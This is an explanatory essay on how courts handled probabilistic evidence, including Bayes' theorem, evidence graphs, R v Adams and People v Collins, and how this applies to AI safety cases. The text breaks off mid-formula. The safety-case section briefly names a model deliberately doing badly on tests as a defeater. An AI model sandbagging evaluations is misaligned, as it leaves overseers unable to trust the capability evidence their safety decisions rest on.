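# What courts learned about probabilistic evidence graphs and how it applies to AI safety cases

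## Likelihood ratios, evidence graphs and safety cases

An evidence graph is a diagram that shows how each item in a body of evidence bears on a conclusion. Some evidence graphs only map the argument. Others include probabilities, so that a computer can calculate how probable the conclusion is given all the evidence. Since the 1960s, parties and experts have presented probabilistic evidence to courts in England, the United States and the Netherlands, sometimes as one number for one forensic finding and sometimes as a calculation covering a whole criminal case. The courts accepted some of it and rejected the rest, for reasons that scholars still dispute. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to use safety cases, a format that comes from nuclear power and other hazardous industries, to argue that their systems are safe enough. A safety case supports that conclusion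 with a graph of claims and evidence.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The usual measure of the strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. Suppose a blood match is certain if the suspect left the stain, and has a probability of 1 in 100 if somebody else did. The likelihood ratio is then 100. A ratio above 1 favours the first hypothesis, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help to choose between them.

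Bayes' theorem, which carries the name of an eighteenth-century clergyman, states what to do with the ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the hypothesis before anyone takes the evidence into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. (Odds of 1 to 4 are the same thing as a probability of 1 in 5.)

*Fundamentals of statistical evidence* (Aitken and Taroni, 2008), a primer for lawyers, illustrates the theorem with an example that the statistician John Darroch gave to an Australian Royal Commission. A man has raped a woman in a town where 20,000 men could have committed the crime. Traces at the scene show that there was one attacker, a miner. The town has 200 miners, and all of them have the same kind of trace on their clothes, in their cars or at home. The police find this kind of trace on a suspect.

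| Men in the town | Carry the trace | Do not carry it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Innocent | 199 | 19,800 | 19,999 |
| Both groups | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

Of the 19,999 innocent men, 199 carry the trace, so the probability of finding it on an innocent man is about 1 in 100. Including the guilty man, 200 men carry the trace, so on this evidence alone the probability that the suspect is guilty is 1 in 200. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence, which here would mean concluding that the suspect has only a 1 in 100 chance of being innocent. Aitken and Taroni also illustrate the error with monkeys, which have two arms and two legs, though it does not follow that anyone with two arms and two legs is a monkey.

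The odds form gives the same answer. The prior odds of guilt are 1 to 19,999. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 199/19,999, which is roughly 100. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 1 to 199. The trace is fairly strong evidence, since it raises the odds about a hundredfold, but guilt remains very improbable because the prior odds were so low.

Aitken and Taroni also use the formula to divide the work at a trial. The forensic scientist supplies the likelihood ratio and needs no view about the prior odds, because the prior and posterior odds are for the judge and jury to assess. (In *R v Adams* the defence went further and invited the jurors to do the whole calculation themselves.) The division is not completely clean, because a likelihood ratio depends on the rival hypothesis, which comes from the arguments in the case. Their example is a murder in Hamilton, New Zealand, in 1992.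 A witness saw a man of Maori appearance running from the scene, and the police found blood there that was not the victim's. The frequency of DNA profiles differs between populations. If the accused admits that he was the running man but denies the killing, the court knows nothing about the killer's ancestry, and the scientist should use the frequency of the profile in New Zealand as a whole. If he argues instead that the witness picked out the wrong man, there is still reason to think the killer was Maori, and the scientist should use the Maori frequency, which gives a different likelihood ratio for the same blood.

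### Independence and double counting

We can combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying the prior odds by each likelihood ratio in turn, but only if the pieces are conditionally independent. Two pieces are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one does not change the probability of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example with prior odds of guilt of 1 to 1,000, a hair-colour match with a likelihood ratio of 40 and a DNA match with a likelihood ratio of 200. If the two matches are conditionally independent, the posterior odds are 40 × 200 ÷ 1,000, or 8 to 1 in favour of guilt.

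An example with two witnesses shows how much the condition matters. Suppose each states that she saw the defendant near the scene, and that such a statement has a probability of 0.5 if he is guilty and 0.1 if he is innocent. On its own, each statement has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the women observed and reported separately, the probability of getting both statements is 0.25 given guilt and 0.01 given innocence, so the combined likelihood ratio is 25. Suppose instead that the second woman saw nothing and merely repeats what the first told her. Once the first has made her statement, the second is certain to repeat it whether or not the defendant is guilty. The second statement therefore has a ratio of 1, and the combined ratio is still 5. If the prior odds of guilt were 1 to 10, the probability of guilt would be about 71% with separate reports and about 33% with a repeated one.

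In both situations, the joint ratio equals the ratio of the first item multiplied by the ratio of the second *given the first*. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) points out that probability theory doesn't require anyone to assess evidence item by item. Assessing related items jointly helps to avoid counting them twice. The paper also describes a case in which agreement is especially valuable. One witness tells a story that would clear the defendant but is odd enough to raise a suspicion that she made it up. Then a second, independent witness tells the same story. Two liars would be unlikely to invent the same odd story separately, but this reasoning fails if the witnesses have talked.

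Most real evidence falls between full independence and repetition. In *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence*, Juchli, Taroni and Aitken (2025) measure how much weight one piece of evidence loses once another is known. They define weight as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so weights are added where ratios would be multiplied. In one of their examples, a man dies in a brawl, and the police find bloodstains on a suspect's shoes and on the sleeves of his jacket. With the values they assume, the DNA result from either garment alone has a likelihood ratio of about 50. Once the result from the shoes is known, the result from the jacket has a ratio of only about 1.3, a loss of 94% of its weight. The combined ratio is about 63, but an analyst who treated the two results as independent would report about 2,500.

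A second example from Juchli and colleagues, about testing cows for pregnancy, shows a subtler error, which is to multiply the likelihood ratios of tests that detect the same intermediate sign. A blood test and a urine test both detect the hormone progesterone, which indicates pregnancy. Suppose every link in this chain is 99% reliable. One positive test then has a likelihood ratio of about 50 for pregnancy, and two positive tests have a ratio of about 98, far short of 50 × 50. Further hormone tests could never raise the ratio above 99, because that is the ratio for observing the hormone directly. A scan that looks for the fetus is a separate line of evidence, and a positive result multiplies the total by another 99. The two hormone tests are independent given the hormone level, but not given pregnancy, which is what the farmer wants to know about. A claim that two tests are independent is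 therefore incomplete unless it specifies which hypothesis is held fixed.

People combine related testimony poorly without help. *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence* reports experiments in which participants double-counted or overvalued redundant testimony, and even treated contradictory testimony as corroboration. *Parallel evidence schemes*, part of a guide to forensic practice from the Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science, says scientists should justify each assumption of independence, but acknowledges that the scientific literature contains little data for doing so.

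### Wigmore's charts and Bayesian networks

The American jurist John Henry Wigmore published a method for charting evidence in 1913. He thought lawyers had focused on the rules for admitting evidence and neglected how the admitted evidence proves anything. *The Logic of Forensic Proof* (Roberts and Aitken, 2014), a guide for judges, lawyers and expert witnesses, describes the method and its odd history. The proposition to be proved goes at the top of the chart. Testimony and exhibits go at the bottom, and lines run upward through every intermediate step of inference. The opponent's denials, explanations and rival accounts come in from the side. A Wigmore chart is an argument graph, a diagram whose arrows show which evidence and subclaims support which claims.

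Wigmore's original version used a forbidding number of symbols, including twenty-two for degrees of probative force alone, and the legal profession ignored it. A few scholars, including William Twining, Terry Anderson, Peter Tillers and David Schum, revived and simplified it in the 1980s. Roberts and Aitken think that ten or so symbols are ample, and they advise against marking strength on the chart at all, because an impression may look like a finding once it is drawn. The number of lines leading to a conclusion doesn't measure how well supported it is, since one reliable eyewitness will often outweigh five dubious alibis. The revival has stayed largely within universities, and Roberts and Aitken know of few if any practitioners who have adopted the method.

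Charts are good at exposing hidden premises. In *A comparison of graphical methods*, Dawid, Dotto and colleagues (2024) charted the evidence about a kitchen knife from the first trial of Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito for the 2007 murder of Meredith Kercher in Perugia. (Italy's highest court cleared both defendants in 2015.) A defence expert had testified that the weapon entered the larger wound two or three times. To show why this mattered, the researchers had to add the unstated premise that the fatal knife was smaller than Sollecito's kitchen knife. They also set aside twenty items that had no bearing on whether the knife fitted the wounds. One was Knox's worry after an inspector lied to her that there was blood on the knife. The trial court had nonetheless treated her worry as evidence that the knife might be the weapon.

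These charts cannot calculate anything. Schum and the statistician Joseph Kadane tried to add numbers when they studied the evidence against Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, the defendants in a famous American robbery and murder case. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) describes how they derived likelihood ratios for the testimony of seven witnesses, and used Bayesian network software when the relations among the items of evidence became too complex for that method.

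A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain variables whose arrows state probabilistic dependence, with a probability table for each variable. The arrows may not form a loop. In a small network from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one variable is whether the suspect is the murderer (H), and arrows run from it to an eyewitness report (W) and to a blood-type match (B). The table for H holds the prior probability, 0.01. The table for W gives the probability that the witness reports seeing the suspect near the scene, 0.7 if he is the murderer and 0.4 if he is not. The table for B gives a match a probability of 1 if he is the murderer and 0.063 if he is not. These tables fix the probability of every combination of states, because the network's structure implies that

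P(H, W, B) = P(H) × P(W | H) × P(B | H)

where the upright bar means "given". From this anyone can reason back to the hypothesis. The blood match alone raises the probability of guilt from 1% to about 14%, and the eyewitness report takes it to about 22%. With three variables this is pencil work. With dozens it needs software, and *Bayes and the Law* (2016) attributes the small influence of Bayesian methods on legal practice partly to the failure to adopt such software, along with lawyers' misconceptions about the theorem and too much reliance on the likelihood ratio.

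Argument graphs and Bayesian networks look alike on paper, but their arrows mean different things. In an argument graph, an arrow means "supports" and runs from the evidence to the claim. In a Bayesian network, an arrow means "depends on" and usually runs the opposite way, from a state of the world to the evidence it tends to produce. Dawid and colleagues drew both a chart and a network for the Kercher knife. One expert, Vinci, had testified that a single knife could have made both wounds. In the chart, an arrow runs from Vinci's testimony to the claim that there was a single knife. In the network, the arrow runs from the single knife to the testimony, so reading it as "supports" would reverse the argument. Dawid and colleagues suggest a probability of 0.9 that Vinci would testify this way if there was one knife, and 0.2 if there was not.

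Missing arrows matter even more. In an argument graph, a missing arrow between two testimonies means only that nobody has argued from one to the other, but in a Bayesian network the analyst who leaves it out is asserting that the two are independent, given the variables on which they depend. Dawid and colleagues drew no arrows between Vinci's testimony and that of two other experts on the same point, and they warn that this might be unreasonable if the witnesses had conferred. In the example of the two women who saw the defendant, the difference between 25 and 5 depends entirely on whether the analyst draws an arrow from the first statement to the second. A network's strongest assumptions can therefore be its missing arrows, which are easy to overlook.

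Adding numbers to a network does not make it objective. Dawid and colleagues filled in a few nominal probabilities and left most of the probability tables empty because defensible values were hard to find. Separate teams drew their graphs from the same list of statements but linked the statements differently. Dawid and colleagues regard whether and how to attach probabilities to a Wigmore chart as an open question.

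### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers often draw it as an argument graph, with the main claim at the top, the subclaims that together are meant to establish it below, and the evidence at the bottom. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a highly capable general-purpose AI system. The main claim is that the system's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year. The sketch relies on an inability argument, which is an argument that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. Experts first identify which capabilities would be dangerous. The evidence that the system lacks them comes from evaluations, reports from outside testers who try to draw out harmful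 behaviour, and a forecast of later improvements.

Two further terms describe where such an argument can fail. A sideclaim is a stated condition that must hold for a step in the argument to be sound. For example, poor test scores show that a model cannot do something only if the testers elicited its best performance, and two tests count as separate evidence only if they are independent in the sense explained above. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes such a condition. It allows a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and the developer must write a new case once the system has used up that margin. A defeater is a specific doubt that would break or weaken a claim or a step if true, such as that the model deliberately did badly on the tests. Buhl and colleagues would also have developers explain how confident they are in each claim. Confidence here means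 an assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true, and some researchers now use these probabilities in calculations.

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes them as part of a change in regulation. Regulators had previously checked that a design complied with prescribed rules, but now they set goals, and the operator, who knew the plant best, had to show that it met them. The King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash and Piper Alpha oil platform explosion of 1988 led the railway and offshore oil industries to adopt the method. It also became common in aviation and defence, and later reached self-driving cars. By 2024 academics, governments and developers including Anthropic and Google DeepMind were considering it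 for the most capable AI models. Buhl and colleagues see flexibility as its main attraction, because the developer can choose whatever methods suit a fast-changing technology but has to justify the choice, and the system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds.

Experience with safety cases in other fields is only moderately encouraging. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the review warned that a safety case can become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues accept that industries have adopted safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. According to Buhl and colleagues, practitioners mostly believe that they do, while critics say an adequate case is so hard to write or review that the result is false assurance. Habli and colleagues also object that much of the work on frontier AI models focuses on what a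 model could do in isolation, with too little attention to the wider system and the people around it.

In any industry, the person who makes the decision has rarely built the argument behind it. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board of directors or a regulator then acts on it. Similarly, a court receives evidence graphs from an expert or a party. Roberts and Aitken remark that a chart is most useful to the person who drew it, and that someone with other preoccupations would have drawn a different one. A judge who receives a Bayesian network and a regulator who receives a safety case therefore both need to work out how to read a complex evidential argument that someone else has built.

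## The jury given Bayes' theorem in R v Adams

In January 1995 an English jury convicted Denis Adams of rape, after a defence statistician had shown them how to weigh all the evidence with Bayes' theorem. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. The second jury received calculators and a form for doing the calculation, and they also convicted Adams. In 1997 the court dismissed his second appeal and ruled that experts should not offer juries this kind of help in cases like his.

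### A DNA match against the rest of the evidence

The attack took place early on 6 April 1991, in a town north of London. Doyle recounts in *Bayes' Theorem* that a man asked a young woman for the time as she walked home through a park, and attacked her from behind when she looked at her watch. She described him as white, clean-shaven and about 20 to 25 years old. The police recovered a DNA profile, but it matched nobody in their local database until 1993, when they arrested Adams over a different sexual offence and added his profile.

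Apart from the DNA, little connected Adams with the crime except that he lived locally. The victim did not pick him out of a line-up, and she estimated his age as 40 to 42, according to the Open University's *Expert evidence and forensic science in the courtroom*. He was 37. His girlfriend gave him an alibi, which nobody challenged at the trial. The prosecution's expert put the match probability, the probability that a randomly chosen unrelated man would have the same DNA profile, at 1 in 200 million. The defence said that 1 in 20 million, or even 1 in 2 million, could be more appropriate.

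The defence wanted the jury to use Bayes' theorem because the prosecution had an impressive number for its DNA evidence, while the evidence in Adams's favour had no number attached. Balding (1997) writes in *Probable cause?* that Adams's lawyers feared the DNA would overwhelm the jury. English courts already knew to watch for the prosecutor's fallacy. In 1993 the Court of Appeal had quashed Andrew Deen's conviction, partly because prosecution witnesses committed the fallacy with a figure of 1 in 3 million. But a juror who avoids the fallacy still doesn't know how much weight to give a failed identification against a DNA match.

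The defence therefore called the statistician Peter Donnelly, who later described how he came to explain Bayes' theorem to a judge and jury (Donnelly, 2005). He had to find numbers for evidence that isn't numerical, such as the credibility of an alibi witness. Balding reports that Donnelly suggested values jurors might well find reasonable. The prosecution raised no objection.

### The calculation

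Aitken and Taroni give a set of illustrative figures for the trial. The prior odds of guilt are 200,000 to 1 against. Balding explains the choice as roughly the number of men in the area at the time, so that Adams starts out no more likely to be the attacker than any of the others. Aitken and Taroni defend this as a workable reading of "innocent until proven guilty". (A juror who took the phrase to mean a prior probability of zero could never convict anyone, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.)

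The identification evidence comes next. The probability that the victim would describe somebody so different from Adams and then fail to pick him out is set at 0.1 if he was the attacker and 0.9 if he was not. The high second figure makes sense because the police found Adams through a database, not his appearance, so an innocent man in his position would probably not look like the attacker. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1/9, which favours innocence.

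The assumed probability of the alibi evidence is 0.25 if Adams was guilty and 0.5 if he was innocent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The probabilities aren't 0 and 1 because a guilty man may still find someone to vouch for him, and an innocent man may have spent the night alone.

The calculation treats these two items as conditionally independent, so their ratios multiply:

1/200,000 × 1/9 × 1/2 = 1/3,600,000

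Before the DNA evidence, then, the odds are 3.6 million to 1 against guilt. If the attacker's own profile is certain to match, a match probability of 1 in 20 million gives a likelihood ratio of 20 million. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 20 million to 3.6 million, or about 5.6 to 1 in favour of guilt, a probability of 85%. The three match probabilities in dispute lead to very different answers.

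| Match probability | Probability of guilt from the prior odds and DNA alone | Odds of guilt on all the evidence | Probability of guilt on all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 million | 99.9% | 56 to 1 on | 98% |
| 1 in 20 million | 99% | 5.6 to 1 on | 85% |
| 1 in 2 million | 91% | 1.8 to 1 against | 36% |

English law does not set a percentage for proof beyond reasonable doubt, but few people would think 85% enough. At 36%, Adams is more likely innocent than guilty. The defence evidence hardly matters if the prosecution's figure is right, but if the figure is 1 in 2 million, that evidence turns a fairly strong case into a weak one.

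Accounts of the trial differ on the numbers. Aitken and Taroni write that the jury learned how to combine the figures above with the defence's match probability of 1 in 20 million. The statistician Philip Dawid also arrives at 36% for the lowest of the three estimates, but his account conflicts with theirs on whether the jury heard these values. Balding says that the defence put the final odds as low as 3 to 1 in favour of guilt, or 75%, which is far above 36%, although he too mentions the match probability of 1 in 2 million. With that match probability and the same prior odds, the identification and the alibi would need a combined ratio of 0.3 to produce his figure, but the illustrative values give 1/18, or about 0.06. Balding's figure must therefore rest on different assumptions about the prior odds, the other evidence or the DNA. The table is best read as a demonstration of the method,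 since the jury may have seen different figures.

### What the model left out

The match probability applies to unrelated men, so it did not account for Adams's half-brother, whose DNA nobody tested. The half-brother's profile was unusually likely to match because close relatives share much more of their DNA than strangers do. He was also in his twenties, which fitted the victim's description.

Suppose the half-brother had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing the profile, a figure made up for illustration, and was initially as likely as any other local man to be the attacker. If the match probability for strangers is 1 in 200 million, the expected number of matching strangers among 200,000 local men is 0.001, and the half-brother adds another 0.001. This halves the posterior odds from 56 to 1 to 28 to 1, even before his age is considered. If the match probability is 1 in 2 million, the strangers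 contribute 0.1 and the half-brother makes almost no difference. The omission is therefore most serious when the DNA evidence looks strongest. Testing his DNA could have removed the problem.

Laboratory error has a similar effect. Aitken and Taroni mention contamination and misread results as causes of false matches but leave them out of their calculations. If the chance of a false match were even one in a million, the likelihood ratio for the reported match could not exceed a million, whichever side was right about the match probability. With the other figures unchanged, the probability of guilt could not then exceed about 22%. That error rate is again only an illustration, but the dispute over whether the figure was 200 million or 20 million mattered only if the laboratory's error rate was far below one in a million.

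### Two appeals and a retrial

The Court of Appeal allowed Adams's appeal on 26 April 1996. It found that the trial judge had summed up the Bayesian evidence incorrectly. Doyle adds that the judge should have given more guidance to jurors who preferred not to use the theorem. Balding points out that the result was odd because the defence won its appeal over evidence it had introduced itself.

The judges also said that the jury should never have heard such evidence, but this remark did not bind other courts. A court's remarks are binding only if its decision depends on them, and lawyers call the rest obiter. The prosecution had accepted the method at trial, so neither side argued on appeal about whether it was admissible, and the court said that its view was not conclusive.

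The defence therefore tried again at the retrial in September 1996. This time the prosecution objected. The judge heard the argument without the jury, noted that the appeal court's remarks were not binding, and admitted the evidence. Donnelly doubted whether the approach was practical, but he and the other statistical experts on both sides wrote a questionnaire for the jurors to use if they wished.

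The jurors received questions in pairs, such as how likely the victim was to say that Adams looked nothing like her attacker if he was the attacker, and how likely she was to say so if he was not. They could enter their own figures in boxes and use a formula to calculate the overall odds. This improved on the first trial, where the expert had proposed the values. The jury convicted, but English juries give no reasons, so nobody knows whether any juror completed the form or what odds it produced.

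Lord Bingham, the Lord Chief Justice, sat with two other judges on the second appeal and dismissed it on 16 October 1997. Balding, writing without knowing the outcome, reported that the court had given notice that it would hear argument on admissibility and rule more definitively. The court did use stronger language, calling reliance on such evidence "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment", probably among judges and almost certainly among jurors, and trial judges could no longer treat the question as open.

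The court's prohibition is narrower than its tone suggests. The court held that, in cases "lacking special features absent here", experts should not lead juries to attach mathematical values to probabilities that arise from non-scientific evidence. An expert may still give a match probability for DNA. The ruling did not settle how far scientists may use Bayesian formulas within their own specialities, which became the issue in *R v T*. The ruling concerns juries, but its remark about confused judges gives little reason to expect that a judge sitting alone would accept a similar calculation.

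The exception for special features is hard to interpret because the key passage doesn't say what would qualify. Doyle quotes Donnelly as calling the case unusual because the DNA pointed one way and everything else pointed the other. It is hard to think of a case where a jury would have more need of a method for combining the two. If Adams's case had no special features, the exception may cover almost no cases. The LCCSA's *R v Denis Adams (No. 2)* (1997), a one-line case note, describes the rule as one for "straightforward rape cases", but Donnelly did not see this case as straightforward. *Fundamentals of Probability and Statistical Evidence in Criminal Proceedings*, a 2010 guide for judges, lawyers and scientists by Aitken, Roberts and Jackson, omits the exception from its short summary.

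### The jury's province

The court gave several reasons, some of which could be sound even if others are not. One is constitutional. In its 1996 judgment, the court objected that the method intruded on an area "peculiarly and exclusively within the province of the jury". In the court's view, jurors reach a verdict by jointly applying their common sense and knowledge of the world, not a formula. Lynch and McNally's *Science, "common sense" and DNA evidence* (2003) reads both rulings as restoring a boundary. The defence had tried to put the victim's testimony and the alibi on the same numerical scale as the DNA, and the court separated them again to protect the jury's role.

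The usual reply is that the theorem leaves the jury's role intact, because Aitken and Taroni's division of work leaves the odds to the jury. The retrial left jurors even more to decide, because the form had them supply every value for the non-scientific evidence. This answers the complaint that an expert was telling the jury what the alibi was worth. That complaint had some force against the first trial, where a juror with no idea whether 0.1 or 0.3 was the right figure could easily have adopted Donnelly's suggestion.

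It does not answer the objection to having a formula at all. Balding finds it troubling that jurors may not hear about what is widely regarded as the only satisfactory way to reason under uncertainty, and Aitken and Taroni say that common sense is not always a reliable guide to the value of evidence and that the theorem is a better one. Both points concern whether the theorem is correct, but the court had said that it was inappropriate for jury trials whatever its mathematical merits. A better reply is that English judges already tell jurors how to reason about evidence, and the Court of Appeal soon approved wording for judges to use about DNA evidence. The dispute is then about who may give such guidance and in what form.

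### Numbers for evidence that nobody can measure

The court's second objection was false precision. *Regina v Adams*, the 1996 judgment, calls it "an essentially artificial operation" to confer a percentage probability of guilt on one item of evidence taken in isolation. This misdescribes Bayes' theorem. Jurors had to judge how probable the alibi was if Adams was guilty and how probable it was if he was innocent, not how probable his guilt was given the alibi alone. The court had confused the probability of the evidence given guilt or innocence with the probability of guilt or innocence given the evidence, the same confusion as in the prosecutor's fallacy. The theorem also does not require anyone to take the items in isolation.

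The worry still holds despite the mistake. A juror cannot look up how often rape victims misjudge an attacker's age by fifteen years. Suppose the match probability is 1 in 20 million. If a juror puts the chance that a guilty man's victim would misjudge his age this badly at 0.1, the probability of guilt is 85%. At 0.3 it is 94%, and at 0.01 it is 36%. All three estimates of that chance are guesses, and a form that ends in a single figure for guilt can hide how much that figure depends on them.

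Aitken and Taroni accept that the values may be somewhat arbitrary, but say they can still help people compare the strength of different items of evidence. The Adams figures support this to some extent. The alibi, with a ratio of 1/2, matters much less than the identification, and both matter less than the disagreement over the DNA, where the three match probabilities cover a hundredfold range. The court was content for jurors to hear these scientific numbers, and refusing numbers for the other evidence did not make the case less uncertain.

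### Confusion, and twelve sets of figures

The 1997 court's main reason was that jurors would not fully understand the method and would be even less likely to apply it accurately. Even Aitken and Taroni, who prefer likelihood ratios to other ways of presenting DNA evidence, report that students and practitioners of law and forensic science found them "very confusing" in a survey. The court cited no tests of jurors, however, and Balding replies that although almost everyone who first meets the problem thinks formulas would do more harm than good, few can suggest another way for jurors to avoid the known errors. Doyle retells an example of Donnelly's which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the setting. If the Archbishop of Canterbury dealt himself a royal flush, his fellow players would probably still think him honest, however improbable the hand. People take prior odds into account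 when they know the man, but find it harder to do so with a stranger in the dock and a probability of 1 in 200 million.

The court's most original objection concerned the size of the jury. Two jurors may agree that the identification evidence is weak for the prosecution and still choose different numbers for it. In its 1996 judgment, the court supposed that they could settle the difference only by taking an average, which would reflect neither juror's view, and asked how twelve people could apply one formula when they had a dozen such differences.

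The mathematics partly supports the court here. Suppose two jurors both use a match probability of 1 in 20 million and a ratio of 1/2 for the alibi. One gives the identification evidence a ratio of 1/9 and reaches an 85% probability of guilt. The other thinks that evidence favours neither side, gives it a ratio of 1, and reaches 98%. If they average their final probabilities, they get 91%. If they average the two ratios first, they get 97%, and if they average the logarithms of the ratios, they get 94%. Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising one person's opinion, and it doesn't determine which of these averages a group should use.

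The objection is strong against a single official calculation for the whole jury but weak against a worksheet for each juror. Jurors have to agree on a verdict, and each can reach a view on that separately, so they don't need to average their numbers. The retrial form allowed for this by inviting jurors to enter their own values. Jurors may also disagree about each item of evidence and still agree about the whole. If one gave the identification and alibi ratios of 1/9 and 1/2 and another gave them 1/3 and 1/6, both would get a combined ratio of 1/18. Jurors who never use numbers have the same disagreements and may find them harder to locate.

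### The direction in R v Doheny and Adams

Between the first Adams appeal and the retrial, another panel of the Court of Appeal considered what juries should hear about DNA. The appellants in *R v Doheny and Adams* were Alan Doheny and Gary Adams, a different man from the defendant in *R v Adams*. At Doheny's trial, an expert had calculated the chance of finding all the matching features at about 1 in 40 million. In testimony that Aitken and colleagues reproduce, counsel then asked how likely it was that the stain came from anyone other than Doheny, and the expert gave the same figure. Counsel also asked whether he was sure it was Doheny, and he said yes. The court called the exchange a classic example of the prosecutor's fallacy and said the question about being sure was for the jury.

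In its judgment of 31 July 1996, the Court of Appeal addressed this by turning the match probability into a number of people. The expert states how often the profile occurs and, given the necessary data, roughly how many people in the United Kingdom or a smaller relevant group are likely to have it. The judge then tells the jurors that, if they accept this evidence, probably only four or five men could have left the stain and the defendant is one of them. The jurors must decide on all the evidence whether they are sure that the defendant left it or whether one of the others may have.

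In *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, Lord Justice Phillips explained how to combine a DNA match with other evidence, using the example of a profile shared by 26 men in the country. If the suspect has a convincing alibi at the other end of England, he is very unlikely to be guilty despite the match. If he was near the scene, the match becomes very significant, because it would be an almost incredible coincidence for two of the 26 to have been there. This is Bayesian reasoning without the formula. The size of the male population takes the place of the prior odds, the match narrows that population to 26 men, and the remaining evidence distinguishes between them.

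The figures from Denis Adams's case show how close the two methods are. With 26 million men and a match probability of 1 in 2 million, about 13 men other than Adams would be expected to match, so on the DNA alone the odds are 13 to 1 against his guilt. Narrowing the field to the 200,000 men in the area improves the odds of guilt by a factor of 130, to 10 to 1 in favour. The identification and the alibi divide that by 18, which gives a 36% probability of guilt, as before. Under the Doheny direction, the judge gives jurors the figure of 13 men, and they use common sense to weigh the evidence behind the factors of 130 and 18. "One of about 14 men" is much less likely than "1 in 2 million" to make them think the case is already over. But it doesn't help them decide how much a failed identification should count, which was the question that troubled Adams's lawyers.

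Aitken and Taroni object that match probabilities soon became too small for the direction to make sense. With a figure of 1 in a billion, a judge would have to tell the jury that the defendant was one of no more than six people in the world. Among the 26 million men in the example above, the expected number of other matches would be about 0.026.

They also find a problem with the counting. Suppose the match probability is 1 in 1,000 and the population is 1,000. A judge who followed the direction would say that probably only one person could have left the stain, and that the defendant matches. With no other evidence, the odds of guilt are only about even, although the judge's statement makes the match sound conclusive. The defendant is already known to match, and about one match is expected among the other 999 people. A judge can avoid the error by giving the expected number of matching people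 besides the defendant.

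## Multiplied probabilities and neglected alternatives in People v Collins and R v Clark

The defence in *R v Adams* combined debatable numbers by a correct method, but the prosecutions in *People v Collins* and *R v Clark* presented tiny probabilities calculated by incorrect methods. Both juries convicted. In both trials a witness multiplied probabilities that nobody had shown to be independent, and nobody properly compared the prosecution's explanation for the jury with the other ways the evidence could have arisen.

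### Six characteristics of a couple in Los Angeles

On 18 June 1964 somebody pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Brooks saw a young woman with blonde hair running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a dark blonde ponytail run out of the alley and get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. The police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, a white woman and a Black man who drove a yellow Lincoln with a white top. Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen the driver. At a line-up, the neighbour had been unsure whether Malcolm was the man he saw.

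To strengthen the identification, the prosecutor called a college mathematics instructor, who explained the product rule: the probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor supplied the probabilities himself.

| Characteristic | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1/10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1/4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1/10 |
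| Woman with blonde hair | 1/3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1/10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1/1,000 |

The product is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called his figures conservative and said the real chance of another couple having every similarity was "something like one in a billion". Malcolm appealed, and the Supreme Court of California reversed his conviction by six votes to one in *People v. Collins* (1968).

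The court's first objection was that the calculation had no basis in evidence. The instructor had testified that he could not give a probability for a car being yellow, so the prosecutor suggested one and later invited the jurors to substitute their own estimates. The court doubted that anyone could ever collect the right figures, because nobody could determine afterwards which cars and people might have been at the scene.

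The second objection was that nobody had proved the six characteristics independent, although the instructor had said that the rule required it. The court gave the example of the beard and the moustache. Most men with beards also have moustaches, so multiplying 1/10 by 1/4 counts much the same fact twice. If every bearded man had a moustache, the product would be 1 in 3 million. The factor of 1/1,000 for an interracial couple is harder to assess because the list is ambiguous. The factor was mostly repetition if the prosecutor meant that one man in ten was Black and bearded, since the blonde white woman beside him already made the couple interracial, but not if he meant that one Black man in ten had a beard. The court noted that the trial transcript left some doubt about which characteristic went with which number.

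### The chance of a second couple

The court added that the calculation would have misled the jury even with perfect figures, because no equation could prove that the robbers really had these characteristics. The woman might have been a light-skinned Black woman with bleached hair, or the driver might have worn a false beard. Malcolm's beard was in dispute because he said he had shaved it off on 2 June, but according to other testimony he had a beard on 19 June.

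The court thought that nobody could quantify the risk of such errors. In principle, Bayes' theorem can include it. If there were a 1 in 10 chance that the robbers did not fit the description, the likelihood ratio would fall by only a tenth. The court's more persuasive argument was that jurors would give a number too much weight and neglect the risks it left out.

Nor could the calculation prove that only one such couple existed. In an appendix, the court worked out the chance of a second. Let *p* be the probability that a random couple fits the description, and *N* the number of couples who could have been at the scene. Then

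P(at least one couple fits) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

P(exactly one couple fits) = N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1)

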